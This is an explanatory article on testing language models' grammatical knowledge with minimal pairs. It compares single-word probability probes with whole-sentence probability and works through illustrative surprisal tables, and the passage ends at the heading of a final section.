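# Whole-sentence probability and single-word probability as tests of acceptability in language models

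## Language models, acceptability judgments and minimal pairs

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible string of text. Linguists and psychologists use these probabilities to study what a model has learned about grammar. If a model gives "The author laughs" a higher probability than "The author laugh", it has presumably learned something about how English verbs agree with their subjects, and the researcher can find this out without asking the model any questions about grammar. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built about 350,000 sentence pairs for tests of this kind. Researchers who run such a test must choose whether to compare the probabilities of single words or of whole sentences.

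### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, ask what word is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Most readers would expect "blue", "green" or "clear", and few would expect "refrigerator". Given the text so far, a language model assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one.

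The items are tokens, which are strings of characters that often occur together. A common word is usually one token, while a longer or rarer word may take several. The program that cuts text into tokens is called a tokeniser. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of a tokeniser that splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability".

To get from single tokens to a sentence, researchers use the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

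P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × P(end | w₁ … wₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. Without it, the product would be the probability that a text begins with these words.

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) use the example "The cats annoy Tim" in *BLiMP*, a large set of English test sentences. In the invented model probabilities below, each word is one token and the full stop is ignored.

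| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Log probability (natural log) | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 1/16 | −2.77 | 4 |
| The | cats | 1/1,024 | −6.93 | 10 |
| The cats | annoy | 1/2,048 | −7.62 | 11 |
| The cats annoy | Tim | 1/4,096 | −8.32 | 12 |
| The cats annoy Tim | (end) | 1/4 | −1.39 | 2 |
| Complete sentence | | about 1 in 550 billion | −27.03 | 39 |

Even an ordinary four-word sentence has a minute probability, and for longer sentences the figures become too small to handle. Logarithms solve this by turning the multiplication into addition. The sum in the fourth column, −27.03, is the whole-sentence score, and a score closer to zero means a more probable sentence. Surprisal is the same quantity with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. This sentence has 39 bits of surprisal,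 so one with 44 would be 1/32 as probable. Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how hard a word is to process, as in *Modeling structure-building in the brain with CCG parsing and large language models* (2022).

When a word consists of several tokens, researchers usually add up the tokens' surprisals. Pimentel and Meister found a mistake in how many studies do this. The tokenisers of the GPT family and many other models mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the sum for a word also covers longer words that start with the same tokens. The correction is to multiply the word's probability by the probability that a new word starts after it, and to divide by the probability that a new word starts at the word's own starting position. When Pimentel and Meister applied this to two earlier analyses, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions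 held. Whole-sentence scores do not need the correction, because each word's multiplier is the next word's divisor and these factors cancel along the sentence.

All of this assumes a left-to-right model, which predicts each token from the earlier ones alone. Today's chatbots are of this type. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, instead learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. Jumelet (2024) describes both types in *Finding Structure in Language Models*. In "The ___ annoy Tim", a masked model can use the verb as evidence that the missing noun is plural, whereas a left-to-right model must assign "cats" a probability based only on "The". The chain rule requires predictions based only on earlier tokens, so a masked model does not directly give the probability of a sentence, and researchers have to use substitute scores.

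### Acceptable, grammatical, probable

Predicting the next token takes more than grammar. It also depends on meaning: in Jumelet's example, cats are more likely to meow than to bark. What the speaker probably intends matters too. A word's probability combines everything that makes it likely or unlikely into one number, so linguists distinguish probability from both grammaticality and acceptability.

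A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of the language. It is acceptable if it sounds natural to native speakers, which is usually a matter of degree. Grammaticality is one of several causes of acceptability, and the two mostly go together, but *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020) collects cases where they differ. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many listeners, but it is ill-formed because the first half sets up a comparison between numbers of people and "I" supplies no second number. Speakers who accepted the sentence disagreed about its meaning. Some took it to mean that others besides the speaker had been to Russia, and some that people had been there more often than the speaker had. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical, but few people would find it acceptable. It has the same structure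 as "Cats dogs chase love fish", which means that cats that are chased by dogs love fish.

The classic example on grammaticality and probability comes from Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no part of either had ever occurred in English conversation, so any statistical model would have to rule out both as equally remote from English. Yet English speakers read the first with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second like a list, with a falling tone on every word, and they find the first much easier to remember. Chomsky concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically likely".

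The premise about statistical models has held up less well than the conclusion. A model can assign a nonzero probability to a string that was not in its training data. In 2000, Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found that it gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than its reversal. The two strings are also an early example of a pure reordering, because they contain exactly the same tokens in a different order, apart from capitalization.

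Probability can differ from acceptability even in more ordinary sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a well-trained model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are acceptable, because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". Models sometimes even give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. GPT-2, a left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigned a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about Earth's one moon.

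In a neural language model, no probability cut-off can separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones. A strict grammar would in effect put the cut-off at zero by giving ungrammatical strings no probability, but neural language models cannot do this because the last step of their calculation gives every token some positive probability. A cut-off above zero fails because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, as Marvin and Linzen note, and infinitely many probabilities above any fixed positive number would add up to more than one. They therefore proposed a weaker test, in which two closely matched sentences differ only in grammaticality and the grammatical one should have the higher probability.

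### How researchers collect judgments

A test of this kind compares the model with people's reports of how acceptable sentences are. Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, liken acceptability to loudness or pain, which experimenters can't measure directly and must ask people to report. The traditional name "grammaticality judgment" is misleading because speakers have no conscious access to the grammar in their heads. Experimenters who want judgments of grammaticality have to teach participants the distinction first. For *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, lay participants were told to count any sentence with an error as ungrammatical, however small the error, and any sentence without one as grammatical, however badly written. They then had to pass a short quiz before they could start.

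Some methods present sentences one at a time. Participants answer yes or no, or rate each sentence on a scale, often of five or seven points. Unlike yes-or-no answers, ratings show how large a difference is. But participants may not treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and some use only part of the scale. Magnitude estimation was meant to solve these problems by having participants score sentences in proportion to a reference sentence with a set value, such as 100. Sprouse later found that people cannot make such ratio judgments about sentences, and they may be treating the task as another rating scale.

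For *How Furiously Can Colorless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), Lau, Armendariz and colleagues collected ratings of 250 sentences. They took 50 sentences from English Wikipedia and made four more versions of each by machine-translating it into Czech, Spanish, German or French and back, which damaged many of them to varying degrees. Twenty people rated each sentence for naturalness from 1 (bad) to 4 (good), and the researchers averaged the ratings after adjusting for unusually strict or generous raters. Other participants rated the sentences after reading the three that came before the target in the original article. With this context, the worst sentences gained 0.45 points on average and the best lost 0.08, so a rating depends partly on the setting in which people give it.

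The alternative is forced choice, where participants see two sentences and pick the better one. Schütze and Sprouse recommend it for detecting whether a difference exists, since it is the only common task designed for direct comparison. It is less suited to measuring the size of the difference, which the experimenter has to infer from the share of people choosing each sentence. It also doesn't show how acceptable the sentences are overall, and they could both be very bad. Marvin and Linzen used forced choice because it comes closest to comparing two probabilities from a model.

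Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge each of five pairs from each of the 67 sentence types in BLiMP, for a total of 6,700 judgments. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of cases, but individual judgments matched it only 88.6% of the time, because a majority vote reduces the effect of lapses and disagreements. Warstadt and colleagues compared models with the lower figure, which is a much easier standard to meet.

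Linguists' intuitions about example sentences are quite reliable for textbook material. Schütze and Sprouse report a study that tested 469 data points from an introductory syntax textbook on 440 people without linguistic training, and at most 2% failed to replicate. The results for research articles are more mixed. Hartman and Gibson, with colleagues, retested 100 English contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and found effects that ranged continuously from very large to small or absent. Some pairs that a linguist would label "good" and "bad" therefore reflect only a slight preference among ordinary speakers.

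### Why the sentences come in pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences matched as closely as possible, one acceptable and the other not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The matching controls for other influences on probability. Length is the most obvious, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If "yesterday" were added to the end of the worked example and had a surprisal of 9 bits, with the other figures unchanged, the sentence would be 512 times less probable but just as acceptable. Vocabulary also affects probability, as Cordelia's trip to the store illustrates. BLiMP pairs therefore have equal length, counted in dictionary entries, and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Some researchers instead correct the scores for length and word frequency.

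The two sentences in a minimal pair should also match in topic. BLiMP's sentences come from templates that a program fills with words, and they can be odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible and so the oddity doesn't affect the comparison. This argument works only if the two sentences are about the same thing, which a small difference in spelling does not guarantee. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, but that letter changes how many moons there seem to be. "The moon emerges" is a better partner for "The moon emerge", since both plainly concern a single moon. Hu and colleagues base a formal argument for using minimal pairs on this requirement that both sentences convey the same message.

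The two sentences in the pair about Tim share their first two words and first differ at the verb. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "annoy" and "annoys" after those two words, or sum the log probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence and compare the totals. BLiMP also contains the pair "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?", which differ only in word order. After "Which", one sentence continues with "bikes" and the other with "is". Both are acceptable continuations, so comparing their probabilities at that point doesn't test whether the model prefers the acceptable sentence.

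## Comparing the probability of a single word

A word probe tests a model at only one chosen word in a sentence. With "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Warstadt and colleagues call this the one-prefix method because both sentences start with the same prefix.

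### Agreement tests in 2016 and 2018

Subject-verb agreement suits this method well. An English present-tense verb has two forms with the same meaning, and the subject, which normally comes before the verb, determines which one is correct. Agreement can be difficult because the subject isn't always the noun nearest the verb. In the example, the subject is "keys", but the noun just before the verb is the singular "cabinet". Linguists call a noun that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number an attractor. People make more agreement mistakes when there is an attractor, and a model that matched each verb to the most recent noun would get these sentences wrong.

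Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia. They used 10% to train and tune their networks and kept 90% for testing, so that rare constructions would appear often enough to study. The networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads text word by word while keeping a running memory.

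Their best-known result comes from a network trained with grammatical labels, not from comparing word probabilities. For each sentence opening, the training data included whether the coming verb was singular or plural, and the network made errors on only 0.83% of the test items. They also tested an ordinary language model, which learned to predict the next word without grammatical labels. When they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two verb forms, the error rate was 6.78%.

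The error rate of 6.78% partly reflects how easy most Wikipedia sentences are. A network that was given only the common nouns before the verb, but was trained with labels, made errors on 4.2% of items. On the hardest sentences, with several attractors, the language model did worse than chance. Linzen and colleagues also tested a far larger model from Google, trained on a billion words. On sentences with a single attractor, it had an error rate of 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for their own small model on the same sentences. They concluded that training a network to predict the next word does not teach it agreement, and that it needs more direct grammatical training.

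Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues reversed this conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They tuned their LSTM language models more carefully and tested one on the 2016 sentences. It made far fewer errors than the earlier language models and came close to the network trained on labels. The 2016 failure had come from those particular models, not from the training task.

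They also wanted to know whether a model could pass the test without using grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it might pick the plural "bark" because dogs, rather than neighbourhoods, bark. So they took sentences from treebanks, collections of text with the grammatical structure marked, and replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". For each opening p, they compared P(t₁ | p) with P(t₂ | p), where t₁ and t₂ are the singular and plural forms of the critical word.

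| Language | Correct, original sentences | Correct, nonsense versions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% |

Italian speakers who made the same choices scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, so the Italian models were only two or three points behind. The English figures are the least reliable, since they rest on 41 original sentences, and flawed test items may have caused some of the errors. In one item, the choice after "if you have any questions or" was between "need" and "needs". The intended answer is the verb "need", but "needs" is also grammatical as a noun. A later word might have ruled out the noun, but a word probe doesn't take later words into account.

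### Which verbs to test

A word probe compares only the forms the researcher picked, and the model may assign both a very low probability. In the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, neither form was ever the most probable next word. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that the choice of verbs can change the result a good deal. They separated two questions that earlier tests had combined: whether the model gets agreement right whatever the verb, and whether it will produce a correct verb when it writes text.

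Their toy example has only two verbs, "be" and "exist". After "The keys to the cabinet", an imaginary model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", which is correct, but also gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist", which is wrong. A test that happens to use only "be" gives the model full marks. If every verb counts equally, it scores 50%. To find out how the model will behave when it writes, Newman and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the correct forms and divide by the total for correct and incorrect forms together:

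Model-weighted score = Σ P(correct form | opening) ÷ Σ [P(correct form | opening) + P(incorrect form | opening)]

In the toy example "are" and "exist" together hold 70% of the probability, so the score is 0.7.

They then applied both scores to real models with a list of 3,562 verbs. For GPT-2 they kept the 1,265 verbs whose two forms were both single tokens. In sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", GPT-2 had scored 89% with the few verbs in the original test. With the long list, its equal-weighted score was 65% and its model-weighted score was 96%. GPT-2 would nearly always write a correct verb here, but it gave the wrong form the higher probability for about a third of the verbs on the list.

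Part of this drop may come from the same kind of ambiguity as "questions or needs". "The officer experience" could be an agreement error or the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming", in which "experience" is a noun. This ambiguity does not arise when a clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". GPT-2's score still fell from 99% to 89% on such sentences, so ambiguity does not explain the whole drop. A score from a short list of common verbs probably overstates how broadly a model can apply agreement.

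### Agreement tests in 2026

Researchers still test single-word probability, and many now compare the size of the effect with human reading times. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) measured surprisal at the verb in eleven transformers. One set of sentences followed the pattern "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed", with singular and plural versions of both nouns and the verb.

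The verb's surprisal averaged 5.5 bits when it agreed with its subject and 11.3 bits when it didn't, which makes the wrong form over fifty times less probable. In "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", the plural attractor "posters" weakened this effect, lowering the surprisal of "were" by about 2.4 bits. Human readers similarly slow down less at the wrong verb when a plural noun is nearby. But on sentences such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", the models' results varied widely, and none of the eleven reproduced the human pattern. Success on one sentence type is therefore weak evidence about agreement in general, even when all the models tested succeed on it.

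*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) likewise uses surprisal at the agreeing verb, in a comparison that includes English, German, Russian and Turkish.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, used the probe to address the old objection that a model may only have memorised which nouns go with which verbs. They taught a pair of invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. One noun went with pictures of a single creature and the other with pictures of several. The captions were otherwise identical, so only the pictures showed which noun was plural. They then gave the models sentence openings containing the new nouns and up to three attractors, and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of a verb. There were 700 sentence pairs for each number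 of attractors, and every verb form was a single token. The models chose the correct verb more often than chance for every number of attractors, although less often than with real nouns. They could not have memorised these combinations, because no text had paired the new nouns with a singular or plural verb.

### Two openings, or several words

A probe can also keep the critical word fixed and change what comes before it. For "The cat eats mice" and "The cats eats mice", the researcher compares P(eats | The cat) with P(eats | The cats). Warstadt and colleagues call this the two-prefix method. Both probabilities are for the same word, so it doesn't matter whether "eats" is more common than "eat". The comparison also leaves out the probabilities of the openings.

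The two-prefix method can test some pairs that the one-prefix method can't. "Ever" normally needs a negative earlier in the sentence, so "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The sentences differ in their first word, but "No" and "Most" are both good ways to begin a sentence, so comparing their probabilities would not test the model on "ever". The two-prefix method instead compares the probability of "ever" after "No students have" with its probability after "Most students have".

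Other violations have no single critical word. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, studied sentences like "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise". Here "what" stands for the thing devoured, and the usual place for the object, after the verb, is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. Each requires the other, which gives four combinations:

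| | With "that" (no filler) | With "what" (filler) |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. |
| Gap | *I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. |

The asterisk marks an unacceptable sentence. If S stands for surprisal, the measure is

[S(what, object) − S(that, object)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

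A model that has learned the connection should assign the gazelle a lower probability after "what" than after "that", and the gap a higher one, and both differences raise the total. If "what" made all later words harder to predict, it would raise both brackets equally and the subtraction would cancel the effect.

Wilcox and colleagues took this measure at the word just after the gap, and also summed it over all the words from there to the end of the clause. They needed the sum because "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" could still become grammatical if the next word were "with", followed by a gap. The extra surprisal may therefore be spread over several words rather than concentrated at one. In simple sentences of this type, the measure is typically about 4 bits, according to *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019).

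A single total can hide what the model has learned, because nearly all of the total may come from one of the two brackets. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) therefore reports the brackets separately. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) show why this matters in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*. In "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office", the word "as" means that a main clause must follow. They compared sentences with and without "as", and with and without the main clause about the nurse, and summed surprisal over that region. In all four models they tested, "as" made the main clause less surprising, but in only two did it significantly raise the surprisal of stopping after "textbook". The other two had learned that a main clause may follow, but showed no sign of having learned that one must.

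The same type of design works even when every sentence is grammatical. In "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", readers tend to assume that the dog scratched the vet, and have to start again when they reach "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents the misreading. Futrell and colleagues found that surprisal at "took off" was higher without the comma in all four models. When they replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take an object, the effect shrank significantly only in the two models with the most training data.

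### What a word probe needs

The main strength of a word probe is that it compares probabilities exactly where the violation occurs. Later words can distort a comparison of complete sentences, as Warstadt and colleagues illustrate with "The cats are numerous". Suppose, with invented figures, that after "The cats" a model assigns a surprisal of 5 bits to "is" and 6 bits to "are", making the wrong verb more probable. But people write "are numerous" much more often than "is numerous", so "numerous" might have a surprisal of 18 bits after "is" and 12 after "are". The correct version then has the lower total, 18 bits against 23, so the model passes a whole-sentence comparison but would fail a word probe.

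This precision requires sentences that meet two conditions given by Marvin and Linzen. The violation must be located at a single word, and all the information needed to recognise it must come before that word. Agreement violations usually meet both conditions. The pair with "No students" and "Most students" is unsuitable for the one-prefix form because the violation depends on two words together, and the model has not yet processed "ever" when the sentences first differ.

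In some languages, the information that determines which form of a word is correct regularly comes after that word. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, tested the endings that show who does what in a Georgian sentence. The subject's ending depends on the verb. "The child" is *bavshvi* (nominative) in "The child draws a picture" but *bavshvma* (ergative) in "The child drew a picture". The subject often comes before the verb, so a left-to-right model has to assign it a probability before it has any evidence about the tense. Both forms are acceptable at that point, so preferring either would not be an error.

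The Georgian test has 370 items, each with nominative, ergative and dative versions of the same noun. The model passes an item only if the correct version gets a higher probability than both others, so guessing would score about 33%. Gallagher and Heyer used word probes for five masked models, which have access to the verb when they predict the noun. For two left-to-right models, they used only whole-sentence probability. The word probes gave average accuracies of 88.6% for the nominative, 48.8% for the dative and 24.4% for the ergative, which is by far the rarest of the three in the Georgian treebank they used.

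They also computed sentence scores for the masked models, and accuracy was lower, averaging about 61% for the nominative, 20% for the dative and 18% for the ergative over the same five models. This is not good evidence against sentence scores in general, because they calculated the scores from left to right, which is not how masked models learn to predict. The larger left-to-right model, mGPT-ka, reached 84% on the ergative with sentence scores, the best result of any model by either method.

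### Why a change of word order breaks the test

When two sentences differ in word order, the point where they part is often not where either goes wrong. A little algebra shows what a word probe misses. Let p be the shared opening, a and b the two phrases that change places, and q the shared ending. By the chain rule, the score of the sentence with a first is

log P(pabq) = log P(p) + log P(a | p) + log P(b | pa) + log P(q | pab)

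The sentence with b first has the same formula with a and b exchanged. Subtracting one from the other removes log P(p), which is the same in both, and leaves three differences:

log P(pabq) − log P(pbaq) =
[log P(a | p) − log P(b | p)]
+ [log P(b | pa) − log P(a | pb)]
+ [log P(q | pab) − log P(q | pba)]

When two sentences share an opening, its probability cancels in the comparison. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) use this in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, which tests Basque, Hindi and Swahili. They could compare the probability of the one word that differs in each pair, but they score everything after the shared opening, such as "is good" against "are good" after "The teacher". This gives the same difference as comparing the complete sentences.

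A one-prefix probe compares only the probabilities of the first words of a and b, given p. If the phrases are longer than one word, this covers only part of the first bracket and leaves out the other two.

The BLiMP pair "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" shows how much difference this can make. Here p is "Which", a is "bikes", b is "is John fixing" and q is the question mark. The surprisals below are invented.

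| Position after "Which" | Acceptable sentence | Bits | Unacceptable sentence | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bikes | 14 | is | 2 |
| 2 | is | 3 | John | 10 |
| 3 | John | 11 | fixing | 5 |
| 4 | fixing | 6 | bikes | 22 |
| 5 | ? | 1 | ? | 2 |
| Total | | 35 | | 41 |

A word probe at position 1 compares 14 bits for "bikes" with 2 bits for "is", and so favours the unacceptable sentence by 12 bits, a factor of about 4,000. The model's probabilities are reasonable here, because "Which is" is a common way to start a question, as in "Which is better?", while "bikes" is one of thousands of nouns that could follow "Which". The unacceptable sentence doesn't go wrong until "bikes", three words later. Comparing the complete sentences favours the acceptable one by 6 bits, which makes it 64 times more probable.

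Those 6 bits come from the three brackets. Each bracket is the surprisal for the unacceptable sentence minus the surprisal for the acceptable one.

| Part of the sentence | Unacceptable minus acceptable | Advantage of the acceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase directly after "Which" | 17 − 14 | 3 bits |
| Phrase after that | 22 − 20 | 2 bits |
| Question mark | 2 − 1 | 1 bit |
| Total | 41 − 35 | 6 bits |

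The probe measures the probability of only the "is" in "is John fixing". "John" and "fixing" add another 15 bits to that phrase, which turns a 12-bit advantage for the unacceptable sentence into a 3-bit advantage for the acceptable one.

In some reorderings, the violation is visible at the first word that differs. In "The annoy cats Tim", a scrambled version of "The cats annoy Tim", that word is "annoy", which can hardly follow "The". But even here the probe compares "cats" with "annoy", two unrelated words that differ in frequency and meaning, whereas an agreement test at least compares forms of the same verb, such as "is" and "are".

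The difference in the probability of "bikes" between the two sentences does not measure the violation. In the invented figures, comparing the word's probability gives the right answer, since "bikes" has 14 bits in the acceptable sentence and 22 in the unacceptable one. But "bikes" follows "Which" in the first and "Which is John fixing" in the second, and its probability would differ between those positions even if both sentences were acceptable. In "Is John fixing bikes?", for instance, "bikes" might have only 9 bits, because people often fix bikes. That is 5 bits less than in "Which bikes is John fixing?", which is also acceptable.

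A fairer two-prefix test would compare "bikes" in "Is John fixing bikes?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?", since it follows "fixing" in both. In this invented example, the surprisal of "bikes" is 9 bits in the first sentence and 22 bits in the second. But the test now measures the effect of adding "which" and no longer compares two orders of the same words.

The link between "fixing" and "bikes" causes a further problem, because whichever word comes first makes the other more likely. The link lowers the surprisal of "bikes" when "bikes" comes last, but measuring only "bikes" misses the effect when the order is reversed and the surprisal of "fixing" falls instead. Summing surprisal over the complete sentence includes the effect in both orders.

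## Comparing the probability of the whole sentence

A researcher who compares whole sentences does not have to choose a critical word, so the method suits changes of word order. Marvin and Linzen, however, adopted it to test rules that involve two words at once. "Most students have ever lived here" breaks such a rule, and the whole-sentence score includes both "most" and "ever".

Marvin and Linzen also wanted a better measure of grammar than perplexity, the usual measure for language models. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so a low figure means that the model predicts ordinary text well. But most sentences are grammatically simple, and their words are mostly predictable from their neighbours, so perplexity mainly reflects knowledge of common phrases and of meaning. They cite *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran,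 Bisazza and Monz, 2018), which compared an LSTM with an early transformer. The transformer had slightly better perplexity but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences. Such sentences are too rare in ordinary text to affect perplexity much.

### Marvin and Linzen's test

Difficult sentences are also hard to find in real text, so Marvin and Linzen generated theirs from templates. The simplest template consists of "the", a noun such as "author" or "pilot", and a verb such as "laughs" or "smiles". A program filled each template with every possible combination of words. The vocabulary had under 200 items, but the longer templates have so many slots that the program produced about 350,000 sentence pairs. Marvin and Linzen used separate word lists for people and things to avoid sentences like "The apple laughs".

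The pairs cover subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that normally need a negative. All three depend on the sentence's structure and not just its words. "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" is acceptable, but "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous" is not. Both have "no" before "ever", but in the second sentence "no" is inside the clause about the guards, and its negative force does not extend to the rest of the sentence.

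They tested three models, all trained on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia. The first was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting how often such sequences occur in the training text. If a sequence never occurs, the model falls back on shorter ones. The second was an LSTM language model, and the third was an LSTM that also learned to label each word with the kinds of phrase it can combine with, using text that linguists had annotated.

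For the human comparison, they recruited 100 people online and collected ten judgments for each pair in a sample of the test. They excluded 16 participants who made more than one error on ten very easy agreement pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for eight of the fifteen sentence types, with the acceptable version first in each example.

| Example | LSTM | LSTM with labels | 5-gram | People |
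|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs / laugh | 94 | 100 | 79 | 96 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 57 | 69 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50 | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 84 | 89 | 50 | 78 |
| The senators embarrassed themselves / herself | 83 | 86 | 50 | 96 |
| The manager that the architects like doubted himself / themselves | 55 | 56 | 50 | 87 |
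| No / Most students have ever lived here | 40 | 48 | 6 | 98 |
| No authors that the security guards like… / The authors that no security guards like… | 41 | 73 | 60 | 81 |

The plain LSTM got simple agreement right 94% of the time, but it averaged 50%, no better than guessing, when a clause such as "that the parents love" separated the subject from its verb. In these sentences, it was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, as in "The author that the minister likes laughs", but only 18% of the time when the subject was plural and the other noun singular, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh". People scored 96% and 77% on the same two types.

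The LSTM beat people on two types of agreement. On sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", it scored 99% and people scored 93%. The other type was agreement of the verb inside a relative clause, such as "love" in "The farmer that the parents love swims". The LSTM had little trouble with this verb, which comes straight after its subject, "parents", while people seem to have confused "parents" with "farmer", the subject of the main clause.

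Accuracy also depended on the words in the template. On simple agreement, the LSTM was always right with "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time with "swims". The LSTM with labels was always right when the correct reflexive was "himself" or "themselves", but performed at chance when it was "herself". A model that had learned a fully general rule would not show such gaps.

These results apply to the small networks of 2018. GPT-2 already did far better on agreement across a clause when Newman and colleagues tested it with the same short list of verbs.

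### When the critical word and the total disagree

On the pairs with "No students" and "Most students", the LSTM gave a higher probability to the acceptable sentence only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Marvin and Linzen therefore plotted the probability of each word separately. The LSTM seemed to distinguish the two sentences correctly at "ever", but the unacceptable sentence had already gained a larger advantage elsewhere, probably because "Most students" begins sentences more often than "No students".

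The following invented surprisals show how this can happen. The full stop is ignored.

| Position | "No students have ever lived here" (bits) | "Most students have ever lived here" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No / Most | 8 | 9 |
| students | 13 | 6 |
| have | 4 | 3 |
| ever | 5 | 10 |
| lived | 7 | 7 |
| here | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 38 |

The acceptable sentence is ahead by 5 bits at "ever", so a two-prefix probe at that word would count the model as correct. But the unacceptable sentence is ahead by 7 bits over the first three words, so its total log probability is 2 bits higher, which makes it four times as probable.

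The 5-gram model scored 6%, far below chance, for a similar reason. "Ever" is close enough to "No" for the model to have used the connection, but its training text probably contained too few sequences such as "No students have ever". The model therefore fell back on shorter sequences, where the main difference was between "no students" and "most students". It scored 60%, above chance, on the longer sentences about security guards because the acceptable sentence contains common sequences such as "that the", and the unacceptable one contains rarer sequences such as "that no". Both scores depend on which short phrases happen to be common, so neither is much evidence about grammar.

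Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that "it is not always clear what constitutes a minimal grammaticality contrast", and called their pairs with "ever" less successful than the others. For agreement, the choice of pair is obvious, since "laugh" and "laughs" are two forms of one verb. The pairs with "ever" contrast "no" with "most", which differ in meaning and tend to occur with different words.

A researcher can remove the influence of the opening by also scoring both sentences without "ever". In the invented example, "Most students have lived here" would score 7 bits higher than "No students have lived here". Adding "ever" would shrink the lead to 2 bits, so the effect of "ever" is 5 bits. Wilcox and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction for fillers and gaps. This method requires four sentences instead of two, and a model can show the expected effect while still giving the unacceptable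 sentence the higher probability.

The LSTM's results for agreement show a smaller mismatch. Marvin and Linzen report that in sentences with clauses like "that the parents love", it typically gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, despite its poor accuracy on many of these sentences when whole-sentence probabilities were compared. The two sentences in each pair are identical up to the verb, so wherever the grammatical verb was more probable but the grammatical sentence as a whole was not, the words after the verb must have reversed the result.

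### A direct comparison of the methods

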